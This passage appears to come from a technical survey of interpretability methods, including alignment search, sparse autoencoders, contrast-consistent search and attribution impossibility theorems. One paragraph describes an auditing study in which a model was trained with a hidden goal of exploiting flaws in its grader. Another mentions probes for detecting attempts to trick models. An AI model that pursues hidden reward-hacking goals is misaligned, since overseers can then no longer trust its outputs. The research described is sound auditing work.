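The simplest explanation for Vafa and colleagues' result is that their Transformer never learned the law. This is plausible because Liu and colleagues' long-history networks predicted orbits well while representing ellipses more accurately than forces. The failure on bodies of similar mass also supports this explanation.

However, a low score on the inductive bias probe doesn't prove that a network lacks the relevant knowledge. Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello moves, and their trained Transformer scored no better on the probe than an untrained one. Yet when they trained both to identify whether black or white had more discs, the one already trained on moves was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%. The network had evidently learned something useful about the board from the moves that the probe did not detect.

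Alternatively, the Transformer may have learned the law in a form the method couldn't read. The search allowed formulas long enough for Newton's law and found it from the oracle's predictions, so the formula language was not the obstacle, but the choice of labels could have been. Someone who knows a planet's ellipse and its place on it can calculate the gravitational acceleration, but a network that stores the ellipse would have to learn that calculation from a small number of labels. Vafa and colleagues say their probe avoids this kind of problem because it depends only on whether two inputs share the same state. That is true for Othello, where they gave each board a random label. For orbits, they used weighted sums of masses, positions and velocities, which favour a network that stores those quantities.

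Their small test of language models shows that a system can have access to a law and still not apply it. They gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without saying that the values were forces, and asked for the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, although all three models had been trained on a great deal of physics text.

Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, so it may also have damaged what the Transformer had learned. The only evidence on this comes from Othello, as Vafa and colleagues report no comparable test for orbits. Increasing the fine-tuning from 50 steps to 500 barely changed the Transformer's scores, which suggests that longer training did not cause any damage. The number of labelled examples mattered much more. With 500 examples instead of 10, the score for telling different boards apart rose from 0.36 to 0.85,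 while the score for treating identical boards alike fell from 0.86 to 0.58.

A more direct test would probe the deeper layers of the original Transformer, without fine-tuning, for both the force and the ellipse. Changing each of these values inside the network would then show which one its predictions depend on. Liu and colleagues probed the published network only for its map of positions, so it is still unknown whether the network computed forces, ellipses or something else before fine-tuning.

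## Language models: named variables, unsupervised features and the search for what a model believes

Researchers often run such interventions on language models because people can name many of the variables that correct output depends on, such as which country a city is in or whether a sum carries a one. Once a variable is named, researchers can predict how changing it should change the output. Nobody has reported such an intervention on the orbit-predicting Transformer.

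### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, built a search method on such predictions. *Distributed alignment search* has five steps:

1. Write down a candidate algorithm with named intermediate variables.
2. Choose a layer of the network and decide how many dimensions each variable may occupy.
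3. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source. Rotate both activation vectors into new coordinates, copy the coordinates assigned to one variable from the source to the base, rotate the result back and let the network finish.
4. Make the same exchange in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.
5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to make the outputs agree as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.

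If $R$ is the rotation and $P$ keeps only the coordinates assigned to the variable, the new activation vector is

$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{-1}\big[(I-P)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + P\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

The score is the share of exchanges after which the network and the algorithm give the same output, known as *interchange intervention accuracy*.

A small network from the paper shows why the rotation matters. It receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two neurons compute

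$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

and it answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is more than 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four possible inputs. The candidate algorithm stores each input separately and then checks both. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Copying the first input from source to base should change the answer to "true". If we assume that the first neuron stores the first input, we copy $h_1 = 0.60$ and keep $h_2 = 0.94$. The total is 1.54, so the answer is still "false", and the algorithm seems to be wrong. But if we first rotate the coordinates by 20 degrees, they become exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$. Copying the first one now gives a total of 1.88, and the answer changes as predicted.

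Geiger and colleagues then tested a network with 16 neurons per layer, trained to classify whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. The natural algorithm checks each pair and compares the results. With a rotation of the first layer, the network agreed with this algorithm on 100% of exchanges. Without a rotation, the best group of neurons found by direct search reached only 60%, where guessing gives 50%. A rival algorithm, which stores the first object and leaves all the comparisons until the end, also solves the task perfectly, but no rotation brought its score above 55%. So the method can reject an algorithm even when all its answers are correct.

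A perfect score doesn't prove that a layer stores the candidate algorithm's variables. Geiger and colleagues also studied BERT, an early language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and a "not" in both reverses the implication. The candidate algorithm stores whether the first word implies the second and whether there is a "not", and it scored 100%. But when the researchers searched within the directions assigned to the relation between the words, they found the identity of an individual word, with 97% to 98% accuracy. The layer apparently stored the two words, and the network computed their relation later. Exchanging both words also exchanges their relation, so the first test couldn't distinguish storing the words from storing the relation. In the network that compared pairs, the same follow-up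 scored only 51%, which is good evidence that that network stored the relation itself.

Geiger and colleagues also ran the search on untrained networks as a control. It could not raise the score above chance in small random networks, but it could in random networks with far more neurons than inputs, because there were more random directions to choose from. A more flexible alignment map has the same effect, and with no restriction on the map, almost any network can provably pass the test for any algorithm.

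To use the method, a researcher needs at least part of an algorithm and pairs of inputs for which the algorithm predicts a definite change. This is the strongest kind of structural prior, but the researcher doesn't need to know where or in which directions the network stores each variable.

### Testing the search against unsupervised features

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared this search with less informed methods in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The language models ranged from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, to Llama-3.1 8B, all much smaller than the leading models of 2026.

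One part of the benchmark gives every method the same named variables. For example, a model may store a city's country, continent and language. If we replace the continent stored for Paris with the one stored for Tokyo, the model should place Paris in Asia but still give French as its language. For multiple-choice questions, the variable is the position of the right answer. If we replace the stored position, the model should choose whichever answer is at the new position.

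Distributed alignment search learned new directions for each variable. For the other methods, the units were fixed, and a trained mask selected which ones to exchange. The units were plain neurons (the original coordinates of the activation vector), principal components or features from existing sparse autoencoders. The simplest baseline exchanged the whole vector. The table gives the percentage of exchanges with the predicted result, averaged over layers:

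| Variable and model | Alignment search | Neurons | Autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of answer, science questions (Gemma-2) | 76 | 63 | 54 | 43 |
| Position of answer, colour questions (Gemma-2) | 77 | 63 | 51 | 44 |
| Continent of a city (Gemma-2) | 75 | 66 | 64 | 48 |
| Country of a city (Llama-3.1) | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| Carried one in addition (Llama-3.1) | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |
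| Carried one in addition (Gemma-2) | 31 | 33 | 32 | 29 |

The advantage of learned directions over neurons suggests that these models, like the two-neuron examples, spread a variable over neurons that also carry other information. Sparse autoencoders are meant to solve this problem, but their features did slightly worse than plain neurons in most of the comparisons. Both features and neurons were selected with a mask, and training it required the candidate algorithm and its predictions. The benchmark therefore compares different units, all chosen by someone who knew which variable to look for, rather than extraction with and without prior knowledge.

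In the last two rows, the candidate algorithm may be wrong. Children learn to add 17 and 25 by adding the units, writing 2 and carrying 1. If the model does this, replacing the carried 1 with the 0 carried in 30 + 47 should change its answer from 42 to 32. In Gemma-2, no method did better than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no such variable, or may store it in a form that rotations can't isolate. A model that added with waves, like the networks trained on modular addition, might not carry a 1 at all. Even when the search shows that an algorithm fits badly, researchers have to find a better one by other means.

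### Locating the parts a task uses

The other part of the benchmark asks which connections a model uses for a task, and here the general-purpose scores do very well. A set of connections that can perform the task without the rest of the model is called a *circuit*. Each method ranks all the connections, and Mueller and colleagues then keep only the top 0.1%, the top 0.2% and so on. For every other connection, they substitute the signal from a *counterfactual* prompt, a slightly altered prompt that usually has a different answer. If $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers one answer to the other, the circuit $C$ recovers the fraction

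$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

of the behaviour of the full network $N$, where $\varnothing$ is the network with every connection replaced. The final score is the average distance between $f$ and 1 over all circuit sizes, so 0 is best.

The best method overall was a version of integrated gradients that uses the counterfactual prompt as its baseline and averages the slope over five steps. In 11 combinations of model and task, its error was between 0.00 and 0.22, compared with 0.68 to 0.75 for random rankings. A simpler version that uses only one slope did almost as well.

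These methods don't require knowing how the model solves the task, but the counterfactual prompts contain a lot of information about the task. In the earlier example, John gives something to Mary and the model must supply her name. If the altered prompt swaps the names, the scores will favour connections that help the model choose between the two people in the sentence, whereas if it uses a random name, the scores will measure something different. On this task in GPT-2, the simpler version had an error of 0.03 with counterfactual prompts and 0.29 with average activations. The gap is partly due to the benchmark, which also uses counterfactual prompts to test circuits.

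More exact measurements didn't always help. Replacing each connection in turn and measuring the true effect gave an error of 0.02 on the same task in GPT-2. In Qwen-2.5 the error was 0.49, compared with 0.02 for the integrated-gradients method. Mueller and colleagues ran the exact method on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain part of the difference. The exact method also tests each connection alone, so it can miss connections that matter only in combination, as in the earlier pruning example with cancelling neurons.

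They also trained a small model to use a circuit they had chosen, so they knew which connections were correct. Two versions of integrated gradients scored 0.71 and 0.81 at ranking the connections, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A circuit can therefore reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly without containing exactly the connections the model was trained to use.

Other teams improved on both parts of the benchmark later in 2025. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several rankings and removing connections with unstable effects worked especially well for circuits. For named variables, non-linear maps improved results substantially, but these gains are harder to interpret because a more flexible map can also find structure that the model doesn't use.

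### Neurons for legal reasoning

In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied an even simpler score to larger and newer models. They multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of the correct answer's probability with respect to that activation. They averaged this score over training questions, set the top 0.5% of neurons to zero and tested the model on new questions. As a control, they set the same number of random neurons to zero. The study covers seven models and seven tests: Chinese, American and Swiss law, mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation.

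In every model, switching off the top-scoring neurons nearly always destroyed performance on the test that had picked them out. Onami and colleagues report that switching off random neurons made almost no difference, but this is true of only some of their results. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Model and test | All neurons on | Top-scoring off | Random off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, Chinese law | 68.4 | 0.1 | 66.5 |
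| Qwen3-14B, mathematics | 86.4 | 0.2 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, Swiss law | 14.2 | 1.4 | 43.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Swiss law | 39.8 | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Chinese law | 28.5 | 0.4 | 51.6 |

In the third row, switching off random neurons tripled the score, probably because it changed how often the model gave its answer in the expected format. Random damage is unlikely to have improved the model's knowledge of Swiss law.

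The near-zero scores support the same conclusion. A model that had lost only its knowledge of the law would still get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. Guessing would give about 50% on the common-sense test, which has two options per question, but Qwen3-8B fell from 78.8% to zero. The top-scoring neurons evidently include many that the model needs to give any valid answer.

Comparing tasks is a better control than switching off random neurons, most of which may matter little for any task. In the two Qwen models, switching off the neurons for one task ruined nearly all the others. In three other models, the damage was mostly confined to the chosen task. Onami and colleagues then excluded from each task's set the neurons that ranked in the top 0.5% for all seven tasks, which in Llama-3.1 were 2,055 out of 5,570. Switching off the neurons left in a task's set harmed only that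 task. The three legal tests shared relatively many neurons, although the tests came from different countries and languages.

This is reasonable evidence that some neurons matter more for law than for mathematics or medicine. But the score yields a list of neurons that legal questions depend on, without extracting any legal rule that someone could use to decide a new case.

### Sparse autoencoders and simple baselines

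Sparse autoencoders are meant to offer more, because each feature is supposed to correspond to a concept people can recognise. *AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), tested this on 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models. The concepts came from published descriptions of autoencoder features, so each had a feature that was supposed to match it. Another language model wrote 144 training examples for each concept, half containing the concept and half without it.

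Wu and colleagues tested detection and steering. In detection, a method scores new passages for the presence of the concept. Its result is the probability that it scores a passage with the concept higher than one without it, so chance is 0.5. *Steering* means changing the activations so that the model brings the concept into its answers. A language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 for use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the overall score falls sharply if any of the three ratings is low.

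| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | – |
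| Gradient times input | 0.246 | – |

One of the simplest detectors performed best. It averages the activations for passages with the concept, subtracts the average for passages without it and uses the difference as a direction. The autoencoder feature chosen by its published description did much worse, scoring 0.695. Choosing a feature with the labelled examples instead raised the score to 0.917, so the autoencoder often had a suitable feature, but not the one chosen by its description. But a classifier that only counted words did just as well without using the model's activations. The test passages were apparently easy to recognise from their vocabulary, which makes high detection scores less impressive for every method.

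The two attribution methods scored below chance. Gradient times input scored 0.246, but reversing its ranking would raise that to 0.754, so it did pick up information about the concept. Attribution is not designed to decide whether a passage contains a concept.

Detecting a concept and controlling it also required different directions. Linear probes were among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, where even the autoencoder features did better. As in the digit networks, a probe may detect information that the model doesn't use.

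Two further studies in 2025 tested sparse autoencoders on tasks where they might have had an advantage. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tried classification with few examples, rare categories, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data. A method that already has a list of meaningful features ought to do well in these conditions, because it has less to learn from the labels. The autoencoders outperformed ordinary methods on some of the 113 datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods did not consistently improve results.

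Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful requests, including attempts to trick a model in ways unlike those in the training data. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, the team reports that an ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, while probes limited to autoencoder features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar requests. The team then gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

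The random baselines that Korznikov and colleagues published in 2026 help explain these results. Autoencoders with partly random features were almost as useful for probing as fully trained ones. A researcher who uses labels to choose among thousands of directions can find a few that work, even if training did little to make them meaningful.

### Better labels and unknown concepts

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated the features because it relied on poor descriptions of them. They labelled features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They labelled a feature with a tag if it was active throughout posts with that tag and in few others. After removing rare tags and features that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output, they kept the 50 best matches from each forum.

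With these features, steering on several forums worked about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, though still worse than prompting. Prompting also improved with the new labels, perhaps because the tags were simpler than the old descriptions. But simpler labels can't explain all of the improvement in steering, because the gap between steering and prompting in how well answers used the concept had mostly closed. Features chosen this way also steered better than random ones when both kept their old descriptions.

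This is good evidence that some autoencoder features control the concepts they seem to represent. It doesn't show that an autoencoder has a usable feature for any given concept, because Jørgensen and Hansen started from the best matches, whereas AxBench started from a fixed list of concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen's method also needs thousands of posts that people have sorted by topic, much as the biological models needed annotations.

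A more fundamental reply is that all these comparisons test the wrong thing. Anyone with examples of a concept can train a probe for it, and it isn't surprising that such a probe beats a feature that nobody chose for that purpose. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) summarise this view in their title, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their supervised methods require knowing the concepts beforehand, and describe the two approaches as complementary.

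The argument is sound, but it still needs a fair test, in which people look for something hidden in a model without being told what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model with the hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the system that graded its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The successful teams' tools included both sparse autoencoders and searches through the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed.

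Features can also be less accurate when used for discovery than for steering or detection, because a roughly correct feature can still suggest an idea that a researcher then checks by other means. But an autoencoder's list of features may leave out the important one, and a researcher could not tell from the list that it was missing. Paulo and Belrose (2026) found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, so a concept missing from one list might appear in another.

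### Contrast-consistent search

Researchers sometimes know exactly what they are looking for but have no labels for it. Suppose a model can judge better than any person whether a medical claim is true. Researchers could ask the model what it believes, but it might repeat a popular mistake or say what the user wants to hear. They could also train a probe for truth, but they would need claims that people have already checked, and the probe might learn to recognise what people think is true instead.

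Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a way round this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It takes a question such as "Is Lima the capital of Peru?" and makes two versions, $x^+$ with the answer "yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "no". The researcher records the language model's activations as it reads each version, then subtracts the average "yes" activation from every "yes" activation and does the same for "no". This removes the most obvious difference between the two versions.

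A linear probe then converts each activation vector into a probability $p$ that the statement is true. Training makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\big(p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\big)^2$$

The formula does not use the right answer. Its first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and its second prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. The loss is $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$ if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, $0 + 0.25 = 0.25$ if both are 0.5, and $0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45$ if both are 0.9.

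In tests on six language models and ten sets of questions, the probes were on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. They stayed accurate even when Burns and colleagues used misleading prompts that made a model answer wrongly. As in Liu and Lu's arithmetic networks, the model contained better information than its outputs showed.

The training loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's output means "true". The loss is zero if the probe gives 1 to every true statement and 0 to every false one, or the reverse. Burns and colleagues scored the probe using whichever reading was more accurate, and identifying that reading in practice requires at least a few known answers.

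### Why consistency does not single out truth

In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) found a much larger ambiguity. They proved that the probabilities can satisfy the loss perfectly while following any yes-or-no property of the questions, even one unrelated to truth.

The argument takes only a little algebra. Let $s$ be 1 for the version that ends in "yes" and −1 for the one that ends in "no". Let $t$ be 1 if the correct answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no". Then the product

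$$s\,t$$

is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and it changes sign between the two versions of a question. Now let $r$ be any other property of the question, such as 1 if it mentions a city and −1 if it doesn't. The product $s\,r$ changes sign in the same way. A probe that gives probability 1 when $s\,r = 1$ and 0 otherwise has a loss of zero, but all it reveals is whether the question mentions a city. The method looks for something that reverses when the answer does, and a great many things do.

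This leaves open whether linear probes find such properties in practice, since they can do so only if the activations contain the product $s\,r$ along some direction. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with film reviews, where the right answer was the review's sentiment, positive or negative. Contrast-consistent search generally found the answer on ordinary prompts. But when the researchers randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt, the probes tended to distinguish the prompts by the added word instead of by sentiment. A probe trained with labels could still recognise positive reviews, so the activations still contained that information.

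The random word is artificial, but another experiment used a distraction that could easily occur in ordinary text. When the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review, the probes often detected Alice's opinion. This is a serious problem for finding out what a model believes, because language models constantly represent the opinions of people in the text. Alice's opinions can be as consistent as the truth, so adding more rules of logic to the loss would exclude the random word more easily than the opinions of a well-informed character who is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues expect future unsupervised methods to have the same difficulty.

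Contrast-consistent search assumes that its target is consistent, but this assumption is too weak to identify the target. The probe finds whichever consistent property is most prominent. On many ordinary questions that property is the correct answer, which explains the good results of 2022. Without labels, a researcher cannot tell from the loss when the probe has found a different property instead.

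### Unsupervised elicitation since 2025

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) take a different approach in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They don't look inside the model. They search for a complete set of answers to many questions, such that the model finds each answer likely after seeing all the others. For questions $x_i$ with answers $y_i$, the main part of the score is

$$\sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other questions and answers}\big)$$

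with a penalty for answers that contradict each other. The search begins with a few random answers, adds more and revises them to improve the score. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the answers it has settled on.

The method uses no correct labels, yet on tests of mathematical reasoning and common misconceptions, models trained with it did about as well as models trained on the correct answers. On a third task, judging which of two responses was more helpful, they did better than models trained on labels from paid human workers. These results are stronger than those of contrast-consistent search. To score well, the answers to all the questions must follow a single pattern that the model already recognises, which is a stricter requirement than agreement between a statement and its negation.

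But truth is only one of many patterns that can make answers predictable. Wen and colleagues show this with an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. Their method recovered the preference no better than chance, because nothing in the poems would lead a model to choose it over others. A few labelled examples would have been enough to identify it. In mathematics, a model can easily find the pattern of correct answers, and researchers could confirm that the method had found it because they had the answers. On questions that nobody can answer, the most predictable pattern could be the truth or a widespread mistake, and researchers could not use the score to distinguish between them.

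## What has been proved about extraction without assumptions

Farquhar and colleagues proved that contrast-consistent search can settle on any yes-or-no property of the questions. Researchers have found similar ambiguities in attribution, unsupervised feature finding, alignment search and circuit discovery, some by proof and others by experiment or by listing the explanations that fit a tiny network. The conditions of each result matter, because a proof that rules out a method in general often does not rule out a narrower version of it.

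### Attribution and small changes

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value have two properties in common. Write $\Phi_j(f,x)$ for the score of feature $j$ when the network $f$ receives the input $x$. Let $X$ be the baseline, which is usually one reference input for integrated gradients and a random training example for the Shapley value. The first is completeness. As with integrated gradients earlier, the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, averaged if the baseline is random:

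$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f,x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

The second is *linearity*, which requires a method to score features separately when they don't interact. If $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$, then feature $j$ must get the score it would get if $f_j$ were the whole network.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a method can have both properties, which sound like minimum requirements, and still be useless for answering a question as ordinary as what the network does when one feature changes a little.

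Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score, and has only the attribution to go on. Let $h(\Phi)$ be the probability that the analyst answers "lower" after seeing the attribution $\Phi$. For a rich enough class of networks,

$$\min_{f \text{ rising}}\big[1 - h(\Phi(f,x))\big] + \min_{f \text{ falling}} h(\Phi(f,x)) \le 1$$

The two terms are the analyst's worst-case chances of being right, one for networks whose output rises with income and one for networks whose output falls. Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½, so no way of reading the attribution can guarantee a better result than guessing. The same limit applies to any other pair of behaviours, such as responding to income and ignoring it.

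A network with one feature is enough to show why. Take the input $x = 1$ and the baseline 0. Completeness then fixes the attribution at $f(1) - f(0)$. Here are two networks, with straight lines between the values shown:

| Input | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of network A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Output of network B | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |

Both attributions are 1, but around $x = 1$ the output of A rises and the output of B falls. If we change both outputs at 0 from 0 to 1, both attributions become 0, although both networks are as sensitive near $x = 1$ as before. The attribution depends on the output at the baseline, which is irrelevant to how the output changes near $x = 1$. For a network with many inputs, we can let the output depend on only one of them, and linearity reduces the problem to this case.

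The proof requires a baseline at least partly outside the range of changes the analyst cares about, and a class of networks that can represent functions that bend between the baseline and that range. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

A worst case might be very rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They considered curves of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. For example, when $n = 2$, $x = 1$ and the baseline is equally likely to be 0.8 or −0.8, the attribution is $0.36a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. These have opposite signs when $a$ is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens 31% of the time.

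They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether attributions could predict the direction of a feature's effect, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the usual method for estimating Shapley values, were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did clearly better than guessing on images. The image test was hard because each feature was a single pixel. Still, these were ordinary trained networks, so the problem isn't confined to functions designed to cause it.

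The remedy is to define the question exactly and then test the network directly. For very small changes, the gradient is enough, since it is 1 for network A and −1 for network B. For larger changes, the analyst can try many altered inputs. If the output can't change faster than some known rate, any sizeable effect must extend over a range of inputs, and random trials will eventually land in that range. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect a 1% change in output from 5% changes in ten features, with over 90% probability and no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features. The limit on the rate of change is also an assumption, but it helps only the direct test, since complete and linear attribution still fails with it.

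Integrated gradients can still be useful for some purposes despite the theorem. The method did well in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, where the task was to find the connections that account for the difference in behaviour between two prompts. Completeness means that the method's attributions add up to that kind of difference.

### Two factors that can trade places with their mixtures

Unsupervised feature finding is ambiguous regardless of the baseline. A representation is *disentangled* if each of its coordinates follows one factor in the data, such as the size or brightness of an object in a picture. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) that networks cannot learn such representations from unlabelled pictures without assumptions about both the learning method and the data. Many had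 hoped at the time that the pictures alone would be enough.

Their theorem covers any set of two or more independent factors $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ with a probability density. There are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, while

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for every } i \text{ and } j$$

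So each new factor mixes all the old ones, but the new factors look just like the old ones statistically.

Suppose a program draws discs whose size $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$ are independent, and each follows a standard bell curve around its average. Their joint density is

$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2}$$

This depends only on the distance from the origin, so it stays the same under any rotation. A rotation by 45 degrees gives

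$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

which are also independent and also follow standard bell curves. Large bright discs have a high $u_1$, and large dim ones have a high $u_2$. A second program could pick $u_1$ and $u_2$ at random, convert them to a size and a brightness, and draw the disc. It would produce the same pictures equally often. Nobody who sees only the pictures could tell which program made them, so an algorithm has no reason to prefer size and brightness to their mixtures.

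Bell curves are a special case because their joint density is round, so rotating it changes nothing. If size and brightness are each either −1 or 1, the four combinations form a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees gives a diamond. The new coordinates are no longer independent, since $u_2$ must be 0 whenever $u_1$ is $\sqrt2$. *Independent component analysis* uses such dependence to undo linear mixing, and Comon showed in 1994 when it succeeds. But Locatello and colleagues' theorem allows non-linear mixing, which restores the ambiguity for any factors with a continuous range. We can stretch each factor until it follows a bell curve, rotate the result and then reverse the stretching.

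In the earlier two-neuron network, the same ambiguity means that no method can recover the rule and the noise from the activations alone if both follow bell curves of equal width. If their distributions have some other shape, independent component analysis could find both directions but couldn't identify which one was the rule.

Locatello and colleagues point out that real data may have enough structure for unsupervised methods to work in practice. They tested this by training over 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets. The random starting point and the settings mattered more than the choice of method. They also found no way to identify the good models without labels, even when they reused settings that had worked well on other data.

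Some assumptions remove the ambiguity. Labels can do this, and so can video if the researcher knows how the factors change from frame to frame. Sparsity can also help. If only one factor is present at a time, every data point lies on one of the axes, and a rotation would move the points off the axes. A sparse autoencoder relies on this kind of structure, so the theorem doesn't rule it out, but it will find the right factors only if they are sparse.

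### Alignment maps with no limits

Distributed alignment search requires a complete candidate algorithm and an assumption about how the network stores that algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed how much the results depend on this assumption by allowing any reversible function in place of the search's usual rotation.

They proved that any algorithm that solves a task then aligns perfectly with any network that solves it, under five conditions:

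- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with sentences or digital images.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- Every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output, including ones that no real input produces.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables and leave at least one spare neuron in each layer.
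- The network gives the right answer on every input.

Perfect alignment means that every exchange of values produces the output the algorithm predicts.

The proof turns the alignment map into something like a lookup table. Suppose a network reports whether two bits differ, and an algorithm first computes $v$, whether at least one bit is 1, and $w$, whether both are, then answers "yes" if $v$ is true and $w$ is false. Let the base input be (0, 0) and the source (0, 1). Copying $v$ from the source makes $v$ true and leaves $w$ false, so the algorithm answers "yes".

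To match this, the map translates each activation vector into a value for $v$ and a tag that identifies the input, which is possible because different inputs have different activations. The exchange then produces "$v$ is true, the input is (0, 0)", a combination that never occurs naturally. The map has to translate this combination back into activations, and nothing restricts how, so it can use any spare activation vector that makes the network output "yes". Doing this for every such combination gives a perfect score, even if the network never computes $v$.

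Sutter and colleagues also tested networks that couldn't solve the task, which the theorem doesn't cover. They ran Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences in which one person gives something to another. The candidate algorithm stored the order of the names. With non-linear maps, it scored 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. On a small random network that compared pairs of objects, a non-linear map scored over 80%, where guessing gives about 50%.

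Flexible maps also hid differences between layers. In the trained version of the small network, linear maps fitted the natural algorithm well in the early layers and much less well in the third, which looked like evidence about where the network stored each comparison. Non-linear maps fitted almost perfectly in every layer.

Some of their other results are more encouraging. The score was low when the test sentences contained names that were absent from the map's training data. The map had apparently been fitted to particular names, and the theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that it will work on new inputs. The scores of linear maps also rose roughly as the largest model got better at the task, and came close to perfect only at the end of training. One algorithm for comparing pairs, which stores only the first object, stayed near 50% even with non-linear maps, though Sutter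 and colleagues think those maps were too small.

An alignment score therefore means little without a limit on the map. Allowing only rotations assumes that the network stores each variable along straight directions, which is itself a structural prior. If the limit is too strict, the search can miss a variable the network uses, and if it is too loose, the map can do the computation itself. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between these risks, though tests on new inputs and on random networks can expose a map that is much too flexible.

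### Counting the explanations of one small network

Even with strict limits, several explanations may fit the same network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied this by listing the explanations of networks small enough to search extensively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed whether two bits differ.

They tested two common strategies. In *where-then-what*, researchers first look for a circuit, then work out what each neuron in it means. In *what-then-where*, researchers start from a candidate algorithm, as in alignment search, and look for the neurons that hold its variables.

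Neither strategy gave a unique answer:

| Strategy | What the search found |
|---|---|
| Where-then-what | 85 circuits with perfect accuracy, and on average 535.8 consistent interpretations of each |
| What-then-where | 159 perfect ways to place two candidate algorithms in the network, with both algorithms fitting |

This makes more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

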